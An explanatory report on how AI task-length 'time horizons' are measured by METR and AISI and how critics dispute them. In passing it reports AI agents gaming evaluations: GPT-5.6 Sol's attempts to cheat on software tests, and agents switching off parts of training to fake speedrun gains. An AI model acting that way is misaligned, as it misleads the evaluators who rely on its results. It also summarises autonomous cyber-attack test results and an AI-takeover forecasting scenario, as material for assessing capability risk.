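AISI measures horizons on tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

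The February figure doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI's later horizons are not directly comparable with the one-hour result in its December 2025 report. That result was for a 50% success rate, while the later ones are mostly for 80%. AISI also measured the later ones with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, reaching an hour would take about nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed an hour sooner than that. Both solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take people at least eight hours, so their 80% horizons must be well above one hour.

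AISI limits tokens because, without a limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. Under the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. The limit allows a fair comparison between models, but the resulting horizons understate what the models can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

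The six longest tasks are a small sample, and the longest takes only 12 hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, but it has only a few human times for these six. The figures that suggest faster growth, those for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, are therefore the least certain in the series.

AISI also tested models on two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. GPT-5.5 completed one 32-step attack, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed the second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for the shorter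 tasks, and thinks more would probably have helped. Because it has only two ranges, AISI does not estimate a time horizon from these results. The results do support the view that the newest models can complete long attacks and that the improvement isn't limited to one set of short puzzles.

### Why the estimates became unreliable above 16 hours

In the spring of 2026, the best models were solving most of the longest tasks in both METR's and AISI's tests. The results still showed that these models were better than earlier ones, but no longer by how much.

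For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, the interval's upper limit of 66 hours is more than five times the estimate of 12 hours, while its lower limit of 5.3 hours is a little under half the estimate. The interval extends further upward because TH1.1 has few long tasks. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The many results from shorter tasks keep the estimate from falling very far, but there are too few results from longer tasks to do much to keep it from rising.

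Five tasks can move the upper limit a long way because the bootstrap can draw the same task more than once. Suppose a model solves three of the five longest tasks and fails two. In about 8% of samples, all five draws are tasks the model solved. With no failures at the long end, the curve falls to 50% only at a length far beyond any task in the set. In about 9% of samples, at least four of the five draws are failures, and the horizon comes out much shorter. A 95% interval leaves out only the most extreme 2.5% of samples at each end, so it includes many samples of both kinds. METR's full procedure is more complicated, but having so few long tasks has the same effect.

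The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or roughly a year of progress at the rates METR and AISI have measured since 2024. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody can tell from these data whether progress sped up in early 2026 or the jump is a statistical artefact. He quotes David Rein of METR, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

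METR added Mythos Preview to its results page on 8 May 2026, the same day it posted its warning there about measurements above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" is therefore best read as a lower bound. It doesn't show how far the model is ahead of Opus 4.6, since 16 hours is well inside the older model's interval.

### From May to November 2026

For several months, METR published no further horizons on its results page. In August 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 among recent models without a published horizon. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but considered none of the possible values reliable, because the result depended so heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

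METR also began to use other kinds of evidence. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had access to it for ten working days and tested it with five tasks, compared with the 228 in TH1.1. One was a version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a restricted budget. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Five difficult tasks can help answer that, but they are too few to fit a curve of success against task length.

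With no new measurements, some people estimated horizons from other test results. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, each rise of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate assumes that the relation between index and horizon seen in models with shorter horizons still holds for stronger ones. No one has checked it by giving the models enough tasks of that length.

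METR's November 2026 update uses much longer tasks to address saturation. If the best models fail a fair number of them, METR can again put an upper limit on the horizon. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

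The results were much less impressive on tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test designs still improved somewhat, with METR rating those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings rank the designs by quality, but they can't show how long performance takes to double. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

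## Two readings of the results

METR's update of November 2026 estimated that the best models can complete software tasks about a working week long. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months from The Information, a technology news outlet, but gives no success rate for the week-long tasks. People who accept numbers like these draw opposite conclusions. Some believe that models are becoming able to work without supervision, and that the trend is steady enough to give warning of what comes next. Others believe that models are getting better at a kind of software task that suits them, and that this is weak evidence of autonomy.

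### The case that task length tracks autonomy

AISI, METR and the AI Futures Project all think, to different degrees, that task length tracks autonomy. AISI, the most cautious, groups its one-hour result with its tests of autonomy but warns that success in a controlled test may not carry over to ordinary use. METR fits a trend to its results and tends to prioritize measurements that help assess risks from AI autonomy. The AI Futures Project relies on the trend most. This non-profit wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Witkin quotes its description of METR's test as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

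The argument starts from the fact that an agent working alone on a long task has to take many steps, with nobody to correct its mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study from July 2025, suggests that a model's chance of finishing a task may be the product of its chances of success at each step. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step takes a person one minute and that a single uncorrected error ruins the task. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour then makes such an error about once in 87 steps, and a model with a 16-hour horizon makes one about once in 1,400. A model with a longer horizon must therefore make fewer errors or repair more of its own, and either way it needs less help.

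This works only if longer tasks are harder for models. In the original data of Kwa and colleagues, the time humans needed for a task explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success. That is a correlation of about −0.9, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation.

Measuring in human time also puts models of very different ability on one scale. Models usually master a benchmark soon after it appears, and its scores can't be compared with those of the harder benchmark that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits METR with solving this problem. METR's chart places GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, at about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs, at about 50 minutes.

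The horizon grew from two seconds to 16 hours in seven years, which is nearly 15 doublings. It kept growing exponentially even as OpenAI introduced reasoning models and METR changed its tasks and testing software. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis that ErnestScribbler tried.

A steady trend can help a government estimate when models will manage tasks of a given length, and prepare safeguards before a dangerous ability appears. Some supporters think there is already little time to prepare. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. In the same weeks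 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that he expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, to happen in 2027 after all.

Anthropic's evidence is hard to judge from outside because the company removed the most important parts before publication. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace for the speed-up. Cotra is among the most alarmed people at METR, but she too said the debate needs far more concrete evidence, and better evidence.

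### Growth in other kinds of work

METR's original trend is based entirely on software and research tasks. For the July 2025 study, METR looked for similar growth on other kinds of tasks, using nine existing benchmarks that had published scores for many models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to work out both the horizon and the slope of the curve. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. The result depends heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes, the other half take 40, and a model solves 80% overall. A slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 112 minutes, but a slope of 1.2 gives about 57. When METR tried this method on a set of programming-contest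 problems whose slope it knew was much steeper than 0.6, the method overstated how fast the horizon had grown.

| Kind of work | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and competition mathematics | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or a website | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
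| Driving a car | Data on Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by another method | Doubles about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

On computer use, models were about two years behind their level in software but improving about as fast. OSWorld traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor tools may explain some of the gap. They don't obviously explain the gap on WebArena, where models could read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

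Self-driving improved much more slowly. Doubling every 20 months means growing by about 50% a year, while doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year.

Video is the clearest case in which length does not measure difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR thinks that a question about a long video often needs no more steps than one about a short video, and it left video out of the main comparison. Pay was also a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success had no significant relation to what the job paid.

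METR found no kind of work in which growth had clearly fallen below exponential. This makes it unlikely that the software trend comes from a peculiarity of METR's own tasks. The growth rates for individual kinds of work are much less certain. The human times for both mathematics benchmarks depend heavily on one METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on some questions and estimated others from his experience of taking the competition.

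The nine benchmarks also favour work that AI models are relatively good at. They include almost none of the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would leave the slower fields unmeasured.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's trend has so far underestimated progress on METR's own kind of task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues published the next month, the best horizon would have reached about six and a half hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Faisal reports a horizon of a working week for models including Astra, which is about six times as long. Kwa and colleagues also suggested that the doubling time might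 have fallen to four months in 2024, but that rate gives about 24 hours, still less than a working week. The comparison is rough because METR measured Astra on new tasks.

The same paper's longer-term forecast, which Second Thoughts quotes, is that if the results carry over to real software work, AI systems will within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week. At any doubling time between 3.6 and seven months, models would reach a working month on METR's tasks by early 2028, about two years earlier than forecast. Whether they could then do a month of real software work depends on whether the results carry over.

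In early 2026, when the best horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She chose 24 as her middle estimate because growth seemed to be speeding up, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By November the reported horizon was a working week, at the top of her range.

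*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to a reader of tdo's posts, one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best model then was almost three doublings short, though Claude Mythos Preview came close to four hours a few months later. Another reader noted that the scenario also predicted a score of 85% on the SWE-bench collection by the end of August 2025, when the best model had about 75%. Naam writes that by late 2026, the scenario's AI systems were supposed to be finishing software tasks that take people months.

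On the speed of AI research, however, thezvi thinks METR's finding at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario could be too late on this measure and too early on the other, because a developer might get a lot of help from models that can only do short tasks alone.

Forecasts about messier work have done worse. In spring 2025, people on social media used the graph to predict that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. No published measurement shows that this happened. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models still fell short on tasks that depend on judgment.

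### The case that task length reveals little about autonomy

That social-media forecast comes from Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They admire METR's tasks. One is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, which has a 3,000-word specification and takes an expert almost 24 hours. But they object to METR turning such tasks into a single scale that combines human time with a 50% success rate.

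Marcus and Davis mainly argue that two tasks can take people equally long but differ enormously in difficulty for a computer. How long a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, but an ordinary program is as reliable on long passages as on short ones. They think someone could probably assemble one reasonable set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would score 50% on both. They did not build these sets, so the claim is untested. If they are right, GPT-4's four-minute horizon depends mostly on which tasks METR happened to choose.

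Models also fail at some tasks that people finish quickly. In 2025, Second Thoughts noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often complete a 50-minute coding task but could solve almost none of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test, many of which take people a few minutes.

Critics also object that METR chose tasks a program can check, and that this removes much of what makes work hard to do alone. Witkin lists five differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues had themselves identified:

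- A program scores the result, so the task needs little value judgment.
- The agent does not have to work with, or compete against, anyone else.
- It rarely has to be careful with a limited resource.
- A single mistake seldom has serious consequences.
- The surroundings stay largely the same unless the agent changes them.

An agent that moves a company's customer records has to cope with most of these. For example, staff add new customers while it works, and a deleted record may be impossible to recover.

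Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for this kind of messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the 2025 data succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making this METR's main result. Kwa and colleagues answer that progress looked fairly similar at different levels of messiness, but they could test this only up to a score of 8.

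The way developers train models may widen the gap. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easiest when a program can check the result. As Newsroom America explains, this has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and slow to confirm. Progress on METR's tasks could therefore overstate progress elsewhere. Marcus thinks that much of the recent improvement comes from tools that run code and verify results, and that these tools also work best in coding and mathematics. The training data of some models may also have included answers to the tasks. Witkin identified 35 of the task families in METR's main collection and found that 11 of them had public solutions.

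Critics argue that models might be unable to do a job even if they could do every separate task in it. Marcus notes that a software engineer may oversee a project for months or years, and has to decide what needs doing as well as do it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam accepts that the benchmark results may be narrowly correct, but calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

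Critics also object to how the results were presented. Marcus and Davis thought METR's technical paper was mostly careful and included suitable warnings, but that METR dropped those warnings in its blog and social media posts and claimed far more than the study supports. Many readers then took the paper to confirm that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. By 2026, investors were studying the chart and AI companies were competing to top it, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

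METR makes several of the critics' points itself. On its results page, it says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. It points to the context that a newcomer lacks, and adds that most jobs involve dealing with people and pursuing goals that no program can score. It also expects horizons to differ by several factors of ten across valuable work. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

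In March 2026, METR (2026) also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models mastered its tasks. Correcting the curve-fitting mistake that month lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Where the two sides part

METR and its critics agree that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but disagree about whether it is good enough for forecasting. The two sets of tasks that Marcus and Davis imagine for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 40, or just over five doublings. At four months per doubling, an error of that size would move a forecast by less than two years if it affected every model equally. If it affected some models more than others, the growth rate would also be wrong. Fithian found a nearly flat stretch below 30 minutes, which is some evidence that equal steps on the time scale are not equally hard.

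Marcus disagrees that METR's tasks have become too easy for models, because models could still improve a lot if they had to reach a success rate of 80% or 95%. He also doubts that the curves will keep rising at 95% or 99%. METR expects a similar trend at those rates but has no measurements there.

**Transfer to real work.** A large gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work would delay the forecast capabilities, but would not by itself refute the forecasts. As Naam acknowledges, even a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. He rejects the forecasts because he finds that the gap is growing, and the delay would grow with it if that continued. METR said in 2025 that it did not know how large the gap was, or whether performance on real work lagged by a constant factor or improved more slowly. Repeatedly measuring performance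 on the same kinds of real work, with the same method, could settle whether the gap is constant or growing.

Someone who trusts the trend will expect agents to hand over ever larger pieces of work, each with more decisions for a person to check, and has reason to prepare for that now. Someone who sides with the critics will expect people to keep inspecting nearly everything, because they can't tell from a good score on checkable tasks which pieces of real work are wrong. A reader commenting on Marcus's article points out that a 50% success rate can be very useful to a researcher who looks at each result and throws away the failures, but disastrous in a product that sends its output straight to customers. Neither METR's tests nor the critics' essays measure how long it takes a person to check the work.

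A regulator who trusts the trend might require closer testing once a model's horizon passes a set number of hours. The critics' objections to the scale matter most here, because a legal limit, unlike a trend, needs an exact number. If the limit had been three hours in 2025, GPT-5 would have been under it on METR's first task set and over it on the next.

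## Is human working time a sound measure of difficulty?

A limit set in hours depends on accurate human times and on tasks that take people longer being consistently harder for models. Critics dispute both assumptions. Most of their objections affect the exact length of horizons more than their growth rate, and some would make the models look more capable.

### The people who set the times

Witkin objects that METR timed too few people and that they were a biased sample, drawn from its own peers. METR did time few people per task, typically getting about four attempts at each, according to Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen. About half of the attempts failed in the collections of longer tasks, so the length assigned to one of those tasks may depend on only two people. For 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's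 estimate instead.

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, responds to several objections in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026). When METR added random errors to the human times, the results hardly changed. Random errors make some tasks look too long and others too short, and they largely cancel out over many tasks.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, but they don't change the growth rate if they affect every task equally. Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, and using their times would shorten every horizon. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average human times by about 25%. Kwa considers METR's choices reasonable but accepts that they are judgment calls, and thinks it matters most that METR makes them consistently.

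Kwa argues that even an error that grows with task length wouldn't affect the long-run trend much, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the shortest tasks have the right length but the longest take half as long as METR thinks, the range would shrink to about 12 doublings and the doubling time would rise by about 8%.

The same error would matter much more over a single year. In TH1.1, the best horizon rose from 1 hour in February 2025 to 5 hours 20 minutes in November, which is 2.4 doublings in nine months. If the correct November figure were half that, there would have been only 1.4 doublings, and the doubling time would have been more than six months instead of less than four.

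METR can't easily rule this out. In TH1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This objection applies much less to the seven-month doubling time since 2019 than to the shorter doubling times for recent years.

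### Failed attempts and the human horizon

METR leaves out failed human attempts, but it could include them by using survival analysis, which would treat a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. Kwa accepts that this would raise the estimated task times, but repeats the original paper's defence that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

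These failures do count in the baseliners' own time horizon of about an hour and a half, because a failure for any reason lowers the human success curve.

Suppose ten contractors attempt a task that takes successful people four hours. Four finish, two lack a required skill, one has to leave early, and three get stuck and move on because they can earn more on another task. The success rate is 40%, so the human success curve is below 50% at four hours. The three who moved on might well have finished if they had been employees with a week to spend on the problem.

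The human horizon therefore describes how often paid attempts succeeded under METR's conditions, not the length of the longest task a professional can do.

A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, nevertheless uses the human success rates as the standard for models. It measures the task length at which a model's success rate falls below that of the human baseliners. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. At the faster rate, models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

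Comparing two falling curves can by itself produce such a difference. If the human curve is three-quarters as steep as the model's, each doubling of the model's horizon moves the point where the two curves cross by four doublings. The result is therefore very sensitive to the slope of the human curve, which depends partly on when METR's pay scheme made it worthwhile for people to give up.

### The few tasks around one hour

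In December 2025, the blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's first task set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. All of that year's frontier progress took place in this range.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model to reach about an hour, shows how much a few tasks can affect the measured horizon. It succeeded at about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were security contests in which the contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. These failures pulled the whole success curve down, putting the model's horizon at just under an hour even though it had solved more than half of the one- to two-hour tasks. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cyberattacks for safety reasons. If so, the failures had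 more to do with the subject of the tasks than with their length.

Running a model again on the same task often adds little information, because the result is usually the same. Fithian and Nguyen found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. The precision of a horizon therefore depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

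The descriptions of METR's tasks were also public, and many tasks in this range involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas where AI companies were working hard to improve their models. shash42 argues that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without intending to. With so few tasks, solving one or two more would noticeably raise the horizon. Kwa agrees that the small number of tasks is a problem. He calls the original set adequate for its purpose of estimating a trend over several years, but says METR now lacks tasks of two hours or more.

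Small differences in success rate can become large differences in time horizon. A reader of shash42's post compared three models' average success rates across METR's tasks, which were 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's chart, Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's and three times as long as o3's.

shash42 wondered whether METR's formula made exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, tried a different curve and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed it mainly to the tasks and the scores. METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly across doublings, and models' average scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each equal gain in score therefore multiplies the horizon by a similar amount.

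Measuring difficulty by human working time makes sense if each doubling of that time adds a similar amount of difficulty. In the original data, human time explained 83% of the variation in models' average success, but much of this came from the SWAA tasks, which take people only seconds. When another reader left those tasks out, the figure fell to 51%, although the slope of the fitted line hardly changed. METR staff replied that a narrower range of task lengths always lowers this figure. For example, if every task took 47 minutes, human time couldn't explain any of the variation. That is true, but it also means that human time is less useful for predicting which of two hour-long tasks a model will solve than the 83% suggests.

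### A more flexible scale

Fithian and Nguyen tested whether each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several simple curves, which can be steep in one place and flat in another. They required the spline never to fall as human time increased, and they used the same shape for all 26 models. METR had tried splines earlier without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

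They then used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results. A task that strong models fail and weak models also fail is hard, however long it takes people. The main part of their statistical model has two equations:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The first equation gives a model's chance of success, p, from its ability, α, and the task's difficulty, θ. The slope, β, is the same for every model. The second equation predicts difficulty from the human time, t, using the spline, f. The two effects, one for the task's family and one for the task itself, allow a task to be harder or easier than predicted.

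Fithian and Nguyen tested whether the extra flexibility did more than fit chance patterns. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the equations to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Both the spline alone and the full model predicted better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a true time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By this measure, the doublings that took models past one hour were a bigger achievement than the same number of doublings between 2 and 30 minutes.

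METR's chart is still a good guide to progress. Fithian and Nguyen plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them into minutes, and after rescaling these were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight line uses results from tasks of every length, most of them outside the flat stretch, so it ranks and spaces the models well. The errors come from converting ability into minutes, and they mainly affect models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same results.

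This leaves the estimates around one hour largely intact, but gives little reason to trust estimates of much longer horizons. Fithian and Nguyen assumed that METR's tasks were suitable and that the human times were meaningful, and their longest task takes 30 hours. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line, and think another flat or unusually steep stretch is possible. Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate of about a working week falls in this range beyond 30 hours.

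A good fit to past results does not make a forecast reliable either. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also applied item-response theory to TH1.1 and compared four models of progress. The models fitted the existing results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### How much uncertain human times matter

In a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, the blogger ErnestScribbler examined the human working times that Fithian and Nguyen had taken as given. ErnestScribbler wrote the post but had AI write nearly all the code, which is public along with its documentation.

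The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a shared error in the human times could shift the individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With horizons doubling every 131 days, an error that large would move the date models passed one hour about five months earlier or later.

Including failed human attempts raises the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%. With that increase, a model with a published horizon of 41 to 47 minutes would already be at an hour, and models would have passed one hour about seven to ten weeks earlier. Witkin and ErnestScribbler both criticize the human times, but this particular correction suggests that METR's estimates are too low.

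ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower group would need 16 hours for the longer tasks, and METR would be underestimating both the newest models' horizons and the growth rate.

### Newcomers and people who know the code

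Even an accurate time depends on how well the person knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, and a contractor's 40-hour week of work would take a maintainer about 2 to 8 hours. The gap should be smaller for METR's test tasks.

An agent usually starts without the maintainer's memory of earlier faults and decisions, so a newcomer's time is the fairer measure of how hard a task is. However, a newcomer's time is a poor estimate of the time an agent saves an experienced employee.

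No single conversion factor would solve this, since the ratio varied more than threefold even within one repository. Knowing a project helps little when the task is to write a small, separate program, but it may save a programmer hours when a bug stems from an undocumented decision made years ago. Two tasks can therefore take newcomers the same time but take maintainers very different times.

### Measuring in money

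METR (2026) proposed another measure in July, the expenditure horizon, which compares people and agents by cost. It is meant for optimization problems, where the aim is to improve a score as far as possible. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent improves the score more than the person does on smaller budgets, and less on larger ones.

METR wanted to correct two weaknesses of the time horizon. Pass-or-fail scoring loses information about how good a result is, and the time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend on generating text, computing or experiments. The second weakness matters little while agents cost much less than people, and Redwood Research estimates that the leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. Spending matters more when an agent keeps improving its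 result until it has cost as much as a person would.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In an earlier note, METR (2026) said such competitions are useful because they resemble real AI research and their records of past contributions give a rough idea of the human effort involved. Between May 2024 and 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

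METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model judge the effort behind recent contributions. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

METR then gave agents the code behind record 78, from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. It made six runs, each with a budget of up to $10,000. Computing for experiments took up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made apparent gains that disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

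The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. By METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved an improvement of about 4% for $10,000, far more than any agent did. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once an agent has found these, running it again costs as much as before but adds little.

The competition's maintainer thought that about 70% of the best models' changes could be added to the project. He admired one low-level change by GPT-5.5 but regarded most of the others as adjustments to settings. The agents also tried several times to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

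The expenditure horizon still depends on human working time, because METR multiplied estimated hours by an assumed wage. The estimate of hours comes from two interviews and an AI model's judgment, which is weaker evidence than timed attempts. METR expects that an error in this estimate wouldn't change the ranking of the models, since it would affect every agent's result. The measure also requires steady progress that is easy to verify, and it covers only agents working alone. A person using an agent might do better than either would alone, but METR hasn't measured that.

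METR tested none of the models released that summer. *TasteVal* (October 2026), which compared how well AI systems and human experts choose and run experiments, included Claude Opus 5.5. It priced human work at $119 an hour and added computing costs to the agents' costs. On four tasks, Opus 5.5 consistently got better results than people at lower cost. The two cost curves didn't cross within the budgets tested, so the model had no well-defined expenditure horizon on those tasks.

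METR had expected this to happen eventually. If agents were cheaper than humans at every budget across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated, but four tasks are only a small part of it. For problems where agents are already cheaper at every budget, METR suggests measuring how much each further 1% improvement costs when an agent does the work.

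## What success rates of 50 and 80 percent leave out

On tasks at its 50% horizon, a model fails as often as it succeeds. People who hand work to an agent often need a much higher success rate, and cheap attempts are useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded.

### Why METR reports 50%

A success rate of 50% is the easiest point on the curve to measure. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, as in the worked example above, an error of one percentage point at 50% changes the horizon by about 5%. The same error matters far more near the top of the curve, where the 98% horizon is more than twice as long as the 99% horizon.

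High success rates are also hard to tell apart. A model that attempts 100 unrelated tasks once each will complete all of them about 37% of the time if its true success rate is 99%, and about 13% of the time if the rate is 98%, so a perfect record would not rule out either rate.

Kwa and colleagues did not try to measure horizons at 95% or above because they would have needed a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on two tasks in every 100, even a perfect model scores only 98%, which makes it impossible to measure a 99% horizon. The team acknowledges that much real work demands very high reliability and that its task set includes too little work of this kind.

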